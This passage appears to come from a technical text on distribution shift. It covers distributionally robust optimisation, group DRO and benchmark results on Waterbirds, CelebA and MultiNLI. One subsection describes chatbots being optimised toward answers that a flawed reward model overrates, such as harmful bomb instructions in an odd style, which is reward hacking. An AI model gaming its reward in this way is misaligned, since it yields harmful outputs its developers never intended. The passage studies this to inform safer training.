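One can also avoid the problem by learning the features first and applying weights afterwards. Last-layer retraining freezes a trained network and refits only its final linear layer on held-out examples. These often outnumber the features, so the layer can't fit them all and has to compromise. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, analyse this for two classes whose features follow normal distributions, with the squared loss. Let $\pi$ be the share of the rare class and $r=(1-\pi)/\pi$ the usual class ratio, and let $\kappa$ be the number of features divided by the number of examples.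 The weight on the rare class that makes the two classes' error rates equal is

$$r+(r-1)\,\frac{\kappa}{2\pi-\kappa}.$$

When the rare class makes up 20% of the examples and there is one feature for every five examples, this weight is 7, while the ratio of common to rare examples is only 4. If the class centres lie two standard deviations from the midpoint between them, their formulas give an error rate of 5.5% on each class with this weight, and 9.1% with subsampling. In their experiments with photographs, larger weights also worked best when there were fewer examples per feature.

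The formula applies only while $\kappa$ is below $2\pi$. If the rare class makes up 5% of the examples, this requires more than ten examples per feature. With fewer, no weight makes the error rates equal, and the rare class always has the higher error rate.

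## Training against the worst reweighting of the sample

Importance weighting requires the provider to know what its future mail will look like. If it doesn't know, or if spammers will determine the mix of messages, it can assume a limit on how far the mix might shift and train for the worst mix within that limit. This is called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and the test distributions within the limit form its uncertainty set.

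### The game

In a widely studied version, the learner picks a classifier, and an adversary then assigns a weight $w_i$ to each training example so as to make the weighted loss as large as possible. The learner wants the classifier that does best after the adversary has moved:

$$\min_h\ \max_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(h)\quad\text{with}\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \frac1n\sum_i w_i=1,\quad \frac1n\sum_i f(w_i)\le\rho .$$

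Here $\ell_i(h)$ is the loss on example $i$, $\rho$ is the adversary's budget, and $f$ is a convex function with $f(1)=0$, so leaving every weight at 1 uses none of the budget. When $\rho=0$, the game is ordinary ERM. The average of $f(w_i)$ is called an f-divergence. Setting $f(t)=t\ln t$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $f(t)=(t-1)^2$ gives the chi-square divergence.

The weights are density ratios, as in importance weighting, but training does not require knowing the test distribution. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) point out in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* that this approach is also more cautious than most methods for a known shift, because the adversary may change the relationship between inputs and labels as well as how often each input occurs.

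The simplest budget caps every weight at $1/\alpha$. The adversary then raises the weights of the largest losses to the cap until it has used up the total weight, and sets the rest to zero. The reweighted loss is the average loss over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of the examples, known as the conditional value at risk (CVaR).

Suppose that of ten messages, eight have a loss of 0.1, one has a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 3. The average loss is 0.48. With $\alpha=0.2$ the cap is 5, so the adversary gives weight 5 to each of the two worst messages and nothing to the other eight, and the CVaR is 2.0. A chi-square budget of 1 restricts the adversary more on this sample. Its best choice is to give the eight easy messages a weight of 0.57 each and the other two 1.59 and 3.86, for a weighted average of 1.36.

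A test distribution has density ratios of at most $1/\alpha$ exactly when it describes a subpopulation that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training distribution. A classifier with a low CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ therefore has a low average loss on every subpopulation that makes up at least a fifth of the training distribution, including subpopulations nobody has identified.

### Training without searching over weights

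The learner can avoid computing the adversary's weights. For any number $\eta$ and any weights that respect the cap,

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\eta+\frac1n\sum_i w_i(\ell_i-\eta)\le \eta+\frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0).$$

The equality holds because the weights average 1. The inequality holds because no weight exceeds $1/\alpha$ and dropping the negative terms can only raise the sum. If $\eta$ lies at the edge of the worst fraction, the adversary's best weights make the two sides equal, so the CVaR is the minimum of the right-hand side over $\eta$. For the ten messages, $\eta=1$ gives $1+5\times 2/10=2.0$, and $\eta=2$ gives 2.5.

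This form is called the dual. It replaces the adversary's maximisation with a minimisation over one extra number, so the learner can adjust $\eta$ and the classifier together by ordinary gradient methods. If the loss is convex in the model's parameters, the whole problem is convex. Only examples with a loss above $\eta$ influence the classifier. The chi-square budget has a similar dual,

$$\min_\eta\ \eta+\sqrt{1+\rho}\,\sqrt{\tfrac1n\textstyle\sum_i\max(\ell_i-\eta,0)^2}\,,$$

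in which squaring gives the largest losses more influence.

Large models train on small random batches, and the worst examples in a batch need not be among the worst in the sample. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that for CVaR the variance of the gradient still falls in inverse proportion to the batch size. If the adversary instead faces a fixed limit on chi-square divergence, then for any batch size there are problems on which the variance stays large. Replacing this limit with a penalty for divergence restores the result.

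Protection against larger shifts also takes more data. Duchi and Namkoong study divergences for which $f(t)$ grows like $t^k$. A smaller $k$ reduces the penalty on extreme weights, which enlarges the uncertainty set. With $k=2$, the gap between the learned model's worst-case risk and the best achievable worst-case risk shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/2}$, the usual rate. With $k=1.5$, it shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/3}$, so halving it takes eight times as much data instead of four. They prove that no method has a better rate in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors.

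### The guarantee that ERM keeps

A cap on the density ratio gives a guarantee even without robust training. If no example is more than $1/\alpha$ times as probable under $Q$ as under $P$, and the loss is never negative, then

$$L_Q(h)=\mathbb{E}_P[w\,\ell]\le\frac{L_P(h)}{\alpha}.$$

This holds for every classifier, including the one that ERM picks. A filter with a 5% error rate on the training distribution has an error rate of at most 25% after any shift with $\alpha=0.2$. At $\alpha=0.05$ the limit is 100%, which guarantees nothing. The provider doesn't know $L_P(h)$ exactly, but it can use the upper bound from ordinary learning theory instead. In the earlier example with a million filters, that bound was 4.9%, so the test error is at most 24.5% at $\alpha=0.2$.

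The guarantee covers only reweightings, so it doesn't apply to Finnish or respelled messages that never occur in training.

With the 0-1 loss, an adversary reaches the limit by putting as much weight as it can on the filter's mistakes, so the worst-case error rate is exactly $L_P(h)/\alpha$, or 100% if that is smaller. Since $\alpha$ is constant, the classifier with the lowest ordinary error also has the lowest worst-case error. ERM already finds this classifier, so robust training with this loss cannot improve on it.

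For filters A and B from the earlier sections, the uncertainty set at $\alpha=0.05$ includes a future in which all mail is business mail, where A errs on 21% of messages and B on 3%. DRO still picks A, because A errs on 2% of the training distribution and B on 3%, which makes their worst-case errors 40% and 60%. The worst-case reweighting isn't limited to business mail, and the worst 5% for B includes its mistakes on mail from both kinds of customer.

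### The general result for classifiers

Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) proved in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* that the same thing happens with every f-divergence. With the 0-1 loss, a classifier with a lower ordinary error than another also has a lower worst-case error, unless both worst-case errors are 100%.

Their proof starts from the fact that the 0-1 loss takes only two values. The adversary can therefore average the weights of two mistakes without changing the weighted loss and, because $f$ is convex, without exceeding the budget. The same holds for two correct answers. The adversary thus needs only two weights, one for all the mistakes and one for all the correct answers, so the worst-case error depends on the classifier only through its ordinary error rate. The proof then shows that the worst-case error rises with that rate. With a chi-square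 budget of 1, for example, the worst-case error is $p+\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ for an ordinary error $p$ of up to one half, which gives 16% for filter A and 20% for filter B.

A developer who uses worst-case 0-1 error on held-out data to choose settings, such as the strength of a weight penalty, will therefore choose the same ones as a developer who uses ordinary accuracy.

Nobody trains on the 0-1 loss, though, and a surrogate loss takes many values. Hu and colleagues have two theorems about this case.

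The stronger conclusion is that robust training gives the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, at least on every input to which the adversary gives any weight. ERM with the same loss would also give this classifier. The conclusion needs two unrealistic assumptions, that the learner knows the training distribution exactly and that it can choose any function as its classifier. The function $f$ must also be differentiable, and the loss must be classification-calibrated, which means that minimising it without restrictions gives the classifier with the lowest possible error rate. Cross-entropy is classification-calibrated, as are the logistic and hinge losses with two classes. Hu and colleagues also require that the loss treat all classes alike or depend only on the margin.

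The other theorem covers finite samples and any class of models trained by gradients, including neural networks, as long as the output is a single number. When robust training converges, the weighted gradients sum to zero, so $\sum_i w_i\nabla\ell_i=0$. The adversary gives larger weights to larger losses, so $w_i=g(\ell_i)$ for some non-decreasing function $g$. The product $g(\ell)\nabla\ell$ is the gradient of another loss, which rises more steeply than the original where the original is large. The solution of the robust problem is therefore also a stationary point of plain ERM with this steeper loss. If the original loss is convex and the model is linear in its parameters, the solution minimises both objectives. Under a mild condition, which always holds for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the steeper loss is also classification-calibrated if the original is convex, calibrated and margin-based.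 Robust training thus still targets the most accurate classifier for the training distribution, using a different surrogate loss.

Training against the worst reweighting can still return a different classifier from ordinary training, because minimising different surrogate losses can lead to different trade-offs when no available model is perfect. The theorem only removes the reason to expect the new classifier to be more robust in terms of errors.

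Regression is different because the loss used in training is also the loss that matters afterwards, and it takes many values. If one predictor has a squared error of 1 on each of ten examples, and another has a squared error of 10 on one example and 0 on the rest, their averages are equal, but their CVaRs at $\alpha=0.1$ are 1 and 10. Duchi and Namkoong simulated a case in which the true slope changes for the 5% of inputs with the highest values of one variable. Robust linear regression had lower losses in the tail than ordinary regression, but a slightly higher average loss. When the model is correct everywhere and the noise is symmetric with a single peak, the true parameters minimise both the worst-case risk and the average risk.

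In their simulation with a classifier, they trained on 100 examples and then rotated the boundary that determined the labels. ERM had the lowest average loss without rotation, and the most cautious robust model had the lowest after large rotations. But they measured the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the margin, or 0 if the margin exceeds 1. A classifier can lower this loss on its mistakes by becoming less confident, without changing any of its predictions, so a lower loss doesn't necessarily mean fewer mistakes.

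Hu and colleagues tested their theory with linear classifiers on eight datasets. They compared ERM and unrestricted robust training with a restricted version that gives all examples of a class the same weight. The table shows results for four of the datasets. "Worst mix" is the error rate under the least favourable change in class proportions within the budget.

| Dataset | Error, ERM | Error, unrestricted | Error, tied weights | Worst mix, ERM | Worst mix, unrestricted | Worst mix, tied weights |
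|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Letters | 14.3% | 15.2% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 34.7% | 22.5% |
| Satellite images | 25.2% | 30.8% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 47.9% | 39.6% |
| Handwritten digits | 10.0% | 11.5% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 15.9% | 13.8% |

Unrestricted robust training had a higher average error than ERM on all eight datasets, so by the theorem its worst-case error was no lower. Tied weights change the ranking because the adversary can no longer pick out individual mistakes, but they brought no improvement on the satellite images. Group DRO applies the same principle by limiting the adversary to mixtures of groups defined in advance.

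### A budget for sampling error or a budget for shift

The same formula serves two different purposes. It can account for sampling error when the test and training distributions are the same, in which case the adversary's budget should shrink as the sample grows. It can also prepare for a real change in distribution, and then the budget should stay fixed because more training data does nothing to reduce that change.

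In *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, Duchi and Namkoong (2016) worked out what a shrinking chi-square budget does. Write $\bar\ell$ for the average loss and $s$ for the standard deviation of the losses. Since the weights average 1,

$$\frac1n\sum_i w_i\ell_i=\bar\ell+\frac1n\sum_i(w_i-1)(\ell_i-\bar\ell)\le\bar\ell+\sqrt{\rho}\,s ,$$

where the last step is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The adversary reaches this limit with the weights $w_i=1+\sqrt\rho\,(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/s$, provided that none of them is negative. So for a small enough budget, robust training minimises the average loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation. For the ten messages, $s$ is 0.88, and a budget of 1 gives $0.48+0.88=1.36$, as before.

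With a budget of $c/n$, the extra term is $s\sqrt{c/n}$, the size of an ordinary margin for sampling error. If a filter errs on 2% of 10,000 messages, $s$ is 0.14. The extra term is then about a third of a percentage point with $c=6$, whereas a fixed budget of 1 would make it 14 points.

The penalty is useful because, when two classifiers have the same average training loss, the one with the more variable loss is less trustworthy. If the loss is convex, the robust version is a convex problem, but directly minimising the average plus the standard deviation generally is not. Duchi and Namkoong built an example in which the robust method converges at a rate of $\ln n/n$ and ERM converges no faster than $1/\sqrt n$. They call a related setting "admittedly contrived", and they also show that the method can't always outperform ERM. In some problems the penalty adds a bias, although in correctly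 specified linear regression with normal noise the bias disappears for large samples.

Their experiments with real data concern rare classes. One task was to predict whether an HIV-1 enzyme cuts a given protein fragment, using a dataset of 6,590 fragments, of which the enzyme cut 1,360.

| | ERM | Robust training, largest budget reported |
|---|---|---|
| Test error on the rare class | 18.8% | 14.7% |
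| Test error on the common class | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| Overall test error | 6.4% | 5.7% |
| Average logistic loss on test data | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The other task was to assign topics to news articles. For the rarest topic, economics, robust training raised the share of economics articles found from 68% to 77% but lowered the share of flagged articles that were about economics from 89% to 87%. With a budget ten times larger, the second share fell to 75%.

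These gains don't contradict Hu and colleagues. In the enzyme task the overall error fell too, so the robust classifier was also better by ERM's own standard. The steeper loss happened to be a better surrogate there. The budgets were also large, at about 3.4 for the enzymes and 2.5 for the news articles in the notation used here. These are far beyond what sampling error would justify, so the experiments provide more evidence about large budgets than about the theorem on small ones.

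Nobody has a general rule for setting a fixed budget. Duchi and Namkoong (2018) suggest using variation within the available data as a stand-in for future shifts. For instance, one can sort the examples by the value to be predicted, split them into five groups, and choose the budget that gives the lowest held-out loss on the worst group.

### Wrong labels and unavoidable noise

Reweighting by loss alone doesn't distinguish hard examples from mislabelled ones. If the message with a loss of 3 is a bank letter that a user marked as spam by accident, ERM gives it a tenth of the total weight, and CVaR at $\alpha=0.2$ gives it half. If 2% of labels are wrong and $\alpha$ is 0.05, mislabelled examples can get up to 40% of the weight. A more accurate classifier makes this worse, because mislabelled examples then make up more of the remaining large losses.

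The Kullback–Leibler divergence gives even more extreme weights, which grow exponentially with the loss. In the ten-message example, weights proportional to $e^{\ell_i}$ put 63% of the total on the worst message. Hu and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to outliers may explain the poor results of unrestricted robust training in their experiments, and they warn users of robust regression to make sure their data contain no outliers.

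Noise can also distort the results of DRO when every label is recorded correctly, if some test distributions are less predictable than others. Agarwal and Zhang (2022), in *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift*, propose comparing regrets instead of risks. The regret of a classifier under a distribution is its risk minus the lowest risk that any classifier in the class achieves under that distribution. Subtracting that minimum removes the part of the risk that no classifier in the class could avoid.

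Agarwal and Zhang give an example in which a learner must predict a number, with squared error as the loss. The number is always 0.1 under one distribution, and is 0 or 1 with equal probability under the other. The learner can predict only 0.3 or 0.6.

| Prediction | Risk, constant | Risk, coin toss | Worst risk | Regret, constant | Regret, coin toss | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
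| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 | 0.21 |

DRO selects 0.6 because this value lowers the worst risk from 0.29 to 0.26. Almost all of that risk comes from the randomness of the coin, and the reduction of 0.03 comes with a loss of 0.21 where the answer was predictable. Minimising the worst regret gives 0.3 instead.

Regret has its own weakness, which Agarwal and Zhang also illustrate. Suppose one model has risks of 0.5 and 0.9 on two distributions, and a second model has risks of 0.51 and 0.4. Most people would prefer the second. But suppose a third model achieves zero risk on the first distribution and is useless on the second, with a risk of 1. The first two models then have regrets of 0.5 and 0.51 on the first distribution, and these are also their largest regrets across the two distributions. Minimising the largest regret therefore favours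 the first model over the second, although its risk on the second distribution is more than twice as high.

If the density ratios never exceed $B$, the learned model's regret on every distribution in the set is at most the smallest worst-case regret achievable in the class, plus a term of order $B/\sqrt n$. That term improves to order $B/n$ with squared loss and a convex class, if some model has almost no regret on any distribution in the set. Agarwal and Zhang's algorithm alternates between reweighting the distributions and training a model on the weighted data. It has to consider each distribution separately, so it suits a list of candidate shifts better than the set of all reweightings. Using regret also doesn't solve the problem of accidental labels when the class is very flexible. If some model in the class can fit the mislabelled bank letter, the lowest achievable loss on that letter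 is near zero, so subtracting it makes almost no difference.

### When nobody knows the groups

A company may want its system to work for every group of users without knowing what the groups are or who belongs to them. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) considers a speech recogniser that makes more errors on minority accents. Those users leave, the next round of training data contains fewer of them, and they then count for even less in the average loss that ERM minimises.

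They simulated this with two equally large groups. In every round, a thousand new users joined from each group, and existing users stayed with a probability equal to the classifier's accuracy for their group. The classifier was accurate for both groups at first. Chance differences then made one group slightly smaller, ERM improved its fit to the other, and after 500 rounds the data contained almost nobody from the shrinking group. The distribution shift in this simulation resulted from training with ERM.

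Their remedy is a chi-square budget of $(1/\alpha-1)^2$, where $\alpha$ is a lower limit on the share of the smallest group. The worst-case risk is then at least as high as any group's risk, so lowering it limits the harm to every group. The method prevented the decline in the simulated examples. In a text-autocompletion task with paid workers, minority users were more satisfied with it than with ERM.

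The bound is loose, however. If every group has a share of at least 10%, the budget is 81. A filter with a 5% error rate then has a worst-case error of 100%, because putting all the weight on its mistakes uses only 19 of that budget. For the same groups, the cap on density ratios bounds the error at 50%. By the theorem of Hu and colleagues, ERM on the 0-1 loss would minimise either bound as well as the robust method does, so any advantage of the robust method must come from the surrogate loss.

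Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, restrict the adversary in a different way. Theirs is a second model that reads an example's input and label and returns a number $a_i$ between 0 and 1. The example's weight is

$$w_i=1+\frac{n\,a_i}{\sum_j a_j}.$$

The adversary is trained to raise the weighted loss and the classifier to lower it, in alternating steps. The weights average 2 and never fall below 1, so the adversary controls half of the total weight and can't remove anyone from the training loss.

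Most importantly, the adversary can only emphasise examples that its model can distinguish from the rest. A simple model can raise the weight of all wanted mail that mentions invoices, if the filter often misclassifies it, but can't single out a few mislabelled messages scattered at random. This restriction also means that Hu and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply, because its proof requires an adversary that can set each weight freely. A more flexible adversary can find smaller groups but may again give too much weight to outliers. On the small datasets that Lahoti and colleagues used, a linear adversary worked best.

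They tested the method on predicting income, law-school admission and reoffending, and hid race and sex from both models. On all three datasets it ranked cases better for the worst-off protected group than the alternatives did, and on two it also improved the ranking for everyone. Noisy labels made it perform worse. It also depends on the inputs or labels correlating with the hidden groups, as postcodes do with race. If the adversary can't distinguish a group's members from everyone else, it can't raise their weight.

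### An optimiser as the adversary

In all these methods the adversary is a training device, but sometimes a real one appears afterwards without anyone intending harm. Chatbot developers often train a reward model on human judgements of sample answers, then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate on average over the sample, but the chatbot will produce whatever answers score best, including those the reward model overrates.

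Lukas calls this an "error-regret mismatch" in a post on the forum LessWrong summarising a 2025 paper written with Leon Lang, Joar Skalse and others. Regret here measures how far the chatbot's behaviour falls short of the best possible, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Suppose a harmful style of answer makes up 0.5% of the reward model's training data. Lukas gives the example of instructions for building a bomb with every space replaced by a cat emoji. A reward model could give the maximum reward to every answer in this style and be exactly right about everything else. Its average error would be at most 0.5% of the range of rewards, yet a chatbot that always answers in this style would get the highest possible score. This matches the inequality $L_Q\le L_P/\alpha$, which allows an average error of 0.5% to become 100% when $\alpha=0.005$. The paper proves more generally that a reward model can meet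 the error target and still make a bad policy (a rule for choosing answers) optimal whenever that policy stays within a region whose share of the training data is smaller than the permitted average error.

A low enough average error rules this out if every possible answer has nonzero probability in the training data. But the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest answer. If that probability is one in a million and we want a regret below 0.1, the theorem requires an average error of at most about 7 parts in 100 million. This requirement is tight up to a factor of $\sqrt2$.

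Collecting different data doesn't always help. If there are 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one of them makes up no more than 1% of any dataset. The paper shows that no training distribution is safe in this case if an average error of 1% is permitted.

Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving far from its original behaviour, which works somewhat like the budget in DRO. The paper shows that a weaker version of the problem remains, because any fixed penalty still allows a harmful outcome if the worst behaviour is rare enough in the training data.

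All of this concerns what a reward model could do while meeting its error target, not how likely training is to produce such a model. Lukas expects deep learning to do better than the worst case. The chatbot is also a weaker adversary than the one in DRO, because it has no access to the true rewards. Training pushes it toward answers that the reward model overrates, but not toward those that the reward model underrates.

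A natural response is to train the reward model robustly. Hanselle and colleagues tried several robust methods on reward models and image classifiers, and found that the best one depended on the task, the measure of success and the data used to choose settings. Methods that reweight the sample can only use answers that people have rated, so if no answer in the sample has emoji in place of spaces, the adversary cannot put weight on such answers.

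## Protecting known groups, and why it takes strong regularisation

The mail provider may worry only that business mail will become more common, rather than about the worst reweighting of individual messages. It can then label each training message as private or business and train against an adversary that can change only the proportions of the two. This can produce a different filter.

### Reweighting whole groups

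Suppose the training distribution is a mixture of $m$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_m$. Group DRO minimises the largest risk over all mixtures of these groups:

$$\min_h\ \max_{q}\ \sum_{g=1}^m q_g\,L_{P_g}(h)\quad\text{with}\quad q_g\ge 0,\quad \sum_g q_g=1 .$$

The sum is a weighted average of the classifier's risks on the individual groups, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The adversary reaches that maximum by giving all the weight to the group with the largest risk. The objective is therefore $\max_g L_{P_g}(h)$.

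Filter A misclassifies 1% of private mail and 21% of business mail, while filter B misclassifies 3% of each, so group DRO picks B. DRO over individual messages picked A, because its adversary could single out mistakes in both kinds of mail. In group DRO, the adversary can still make every business message 20 times as frequent by raising the share of business mail from 5% to 100%, but it has to reweight all business messages equally, so the theorem of Hu and colleagues doesn't apply.

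To guard against a spurious correlation, people usually define each group as a combination of a label and a value of the misleading feature. In the bulk-mailing example, this gives four groups, such as spam sent through the service and wanted mail sent through it. A filter that uses only the service misclassifies 5% of training mail, including every message in two of the four groups. The filter that uses only the text misclassifies 20% of each group, so group DRO selects it.

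### The training algorithm

Finding the worst group exactly would require a pass through all the training data before each step. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) gives an algorithm that instead keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group. Each step has three parts.

1. Pick a group $g$ at random, with equal chances for all groups, and draw a training example from it.
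2. Compute the example's loss $\ell$, multiply $q_g$ by $e^{\eta\ell}$, and divide all the group weights by their sum.
3. Take a gradient step that lowers the loss on this example, with a step size proportional to the new $q_g$.

Suppose two groups have equal weights, and $\eta=0.5$. The algorithm first draws a business message with a loss of 2, then a private message with a loss of 0.2.

| | Weight of private mail | Weight of business mail |
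|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| After the business message | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| After the private message | 0.289 | 0.711 |

In the first step, the business weight grows by a factor of $e^{1}=2.72$ before rescaling, and the model then moves by 0.731 times the usual gradient step. In the second step, the private weight grows by a factor of only $e^{0.1}=1.11$, and the model moves by 0.289 times the usual step. The business weight keeps rising as long as business mail has the higher loss, and falls once that loss drops below the loss on private mail.

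An earlier algorithm trained only on whichever group currently had the highest average loss, which Sagawa and colleagues found unstable. They proved that, with their gradual version and a convex, bounded loss, the gap between the worst-group risk of the averaged parameters and its minimum shrinks at a rate of $1/\sqrt T$ after $T$ steps. The bound on this gap also grows in proportion to the number of groups, so twice as many groups need at least four times as many steps for the same guarantee. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, so the evidence for them is experimental.

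### Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI

Sagawa and colleagues tested group DRO on three tasks that have since become the standard ones.

| Dataset | Task | Misleading feature | Training examples | Smallest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Tell waterbirds from landbirds | Water or land in the background | 4,795 | 56 waterbirds on land |
| CelebA | Tell blond from dark hair | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 blond men |
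| MultiNLI | Decide whether one sentence implies, contradicts or is neutral to another | Negation words such as "never" | 206,175 | 1,521 implied sentences with a negation |

They made Waterbirds by pasting cut-out birds onto new backgrounds, so that 95% of each kind of bird had the matching background. They used a pretrained ResNet-50 for the photographs and BERT for the sentences.

With the usual settings, both methods fitted nearly all the training data. On Waterbirds, ERM reached an average test accuracy of 97.3% but only 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% on the worst group. To keep the models from fitting the data so closely, the researchers raised the weight penalty, by a factor of 10,000 for Waterbirds and 1,000 for CelebA, or stopped training early. With early stopping, the models made one pass through the photographs instead of 300 for Waterbirds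 or 50 for CelebA, and three passes through the sentences instead of 20. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Regularisation | Dataset | ERM, training | ERM, test | Group DRO, training | Group DRO, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Waterbirds | 100.0% | 60.0% | 100.0% | 76.9% |
| Standard | CelebA | 99.9% | 41.1% | 100.0% | 41.1% |
| Standard | MultiNLI | 99.9% | 65.7% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
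| Strong weight penalty | Waterbirds | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
| Strong weight penalty | CelebA | 40.4% | 37.8% | 93.4% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | Waterbirds | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |
| Early stopping | CelebA | 14.2% | 25.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| Early stopping | MultiNLI | 78.6% | 66.0% | 83.3% | 77.7% |

A stronger weight penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI. In the regularised runs, group DRO's average test accuracy was never more than three points below ERM's.

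When a model fits every training example, the average loss and the worst group's loss are both near zero, so neither objective can trade a higher loss on one group for a lower loss on another. The same problem arises with importance weighting in interpolating models. Test accuracy then depends on the gap between training and test error, which tends to be largest for groups with few examples. A big network can memorise 56 training images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise new ones.

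A strongly regularised model has to make some mistakes, and the training objective determines which ones. Getting all 56 of those birds wrong lowers overall training accuracy by only 1.2 points but gives their group an error rate of 100%. ERM minimises the average loss, so these mistakes matter little to it, whereas group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. This is why the same penalty helped group DRO on Waterbirds but reduced ERM's worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3%.

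Sagawa and colleagues conclude from these experiments that group DRO does no better than ERM without strong regularisation. That is true of CelebA and nearly true of MultiNLI, but on Waterbirds group DRO gained 17 points with the standard settings. The sampling error is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Perhaps training stopped too early for the group weights to lose their effect. They can still affect what a network learns until its cross-entropy is negligible, which can be well after it classifies every training image correctly. Regularisation added another 8 or 9 points, so about two thirds of the total gain over unregularised ERM on Waterbirds came without it.

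### Allowing for the size of a group

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy in the smallest Waterbirds group was 15.4 points lower in testing than in training, compared with 1.0 point in the largest group. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues add a term to each group's training loss $\hat L_g$ and minimise

$$\max_g\ \Big[\hat L_g(h)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\Big],$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group and $C$ is a setting to tune. The added term doesn't depend on the model, so in ERM it would make no difference. Here it influences which group counts as the worst. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, it is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land, so training keeps working on the waterbirds until their loss is 0.23 lower.

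This raised worst-group test accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, but lowered average accuracy there by about three points. On CelebA, it raised worst-group test accuracy from 86.7% to 87.8%. With $C=4$, the method overcompensated and did worse on landbirds on land.

If the loss is convex, minimising the average loss under some fixed set of weights gives the group DRO solution, but finding those weights is as hard as solving the original problem. Without convexity, such weights may not exist. Sagawa and colleagues construct a case with two examples in which the smallest possible worst loss is 0.6, but minimising any weighted average of the two losses gives a worst loss of 1.0.

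In practice, people weight each group by the inverse of its size. After tuning, this gave worst-group accuracies of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA, compared with 91.4% and 88.9% for group DRO. On MultiNLI it gave 64.8%, less than ERM's 66.4%, while group DRO reached 77.7%. One reason may be that small groups aren't always hard ones. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021) found that ERM classified 80.4% of the smallest MultiNLI group correctly but only 77.0% of contradictions without a negation, a group with about 38 times as many examples.

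### Why a larger model can do worse

Making a network bigger also makes it easier to fit every example. In *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) trained networks of increasing width on CelebA, weighting the examples so that each group had equal influence. Average test error fell as the networks grew, but worst-group test error rose from 25.6% for the narrowest network, which couldn't fit all the training data, to over 60% for networks that could.

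They explain this by how many examples a model has to memorise. Suppose 10 of 1,000 bird pictures have the wrong background, and the bird is so hard to make out that a rule based on it fails on 16% of the pictures. A large model can fit all 1,000 by using the background and memorising 10 pictures, or by using the bird and memorising about 160.

When pictures have enough random details, the details of any two pictures are nearly perpendicular as vectors. A linear model can therefore memorise one picture by adding a multiple of its details to the parameters, which hardly changes any other prediction. Each such correction adds a similar amount to the squared length of the parameter vector. Training without regularisation ends at the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the group weights. This classifier is the shortest vector that fits every example with a margin of at least 1, so training favours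 the background and the 10 corrections.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in such a model, with enough random details, the worst-group error is at least 2/3. Without those details, a weighted model can have a worst-group error below 1/4. The theorem assumes that at most one example in 2,001 breaks the correlation, a far more extreme imbalance than in Waterbirds. But in simulations where one example in ten broke it, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5% and the largest models about 55%. Increasing model size did not raise the worst-group error when the groups were the same size, or when the misleading feature was noisy enough compared with the real one.

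After balanced subsampling, half of the remaining pictures have the wrong background. A network that relies on the background must then memorise half the sample, while one that relies on the bird must still memorise 16%. On CelebA, a large network trained on 3.4% of the data had a worst-group error of 15.1%, 10 points lower than that of the narrow network trained with weights on all the data. Their average errors were nearly the same.

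### Balancing the data or training twice

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared such simple methods with group DRO under equal conditions. For each method, they tried 50 random combinations of settings, ran each combination five times, and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data.

| Method | Uses group labels in training | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
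|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 85.5% | 79.7% | 67.6% |
| Training twice | No | 85.6% | 75.6% | 67.5% |
| Group weights | Yes | 87.6% | 84.3% | 69.6% |
| Balanced subsampling | Yes | 89.1% | 85.6% | 68.9% |
| Group DRO | Yes | 87.1% | 86.9% | 78.0% |

On the photographs, balanced subsampling does about as well as group DRO, and each pass through the data takes roughly an eighth of the time. Subsampling also hardly depends on regularisation. When Idrissi and colleagues allowed only weak penalties and no early stopping, worst-group accuracy fell by 1.5 points for subsampling and by 10.3 for group DRO, averaged over these datasets and the toxic-comment set CivilComments.

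MultiNLI is the exception. Only 7% of its sentence pairs contain a negation, so a model has to learn much besides negation to do well, and balancing the groups would discard 96% of the data. Group DRO can use all the data and raise a group's weight only as far as necessary.

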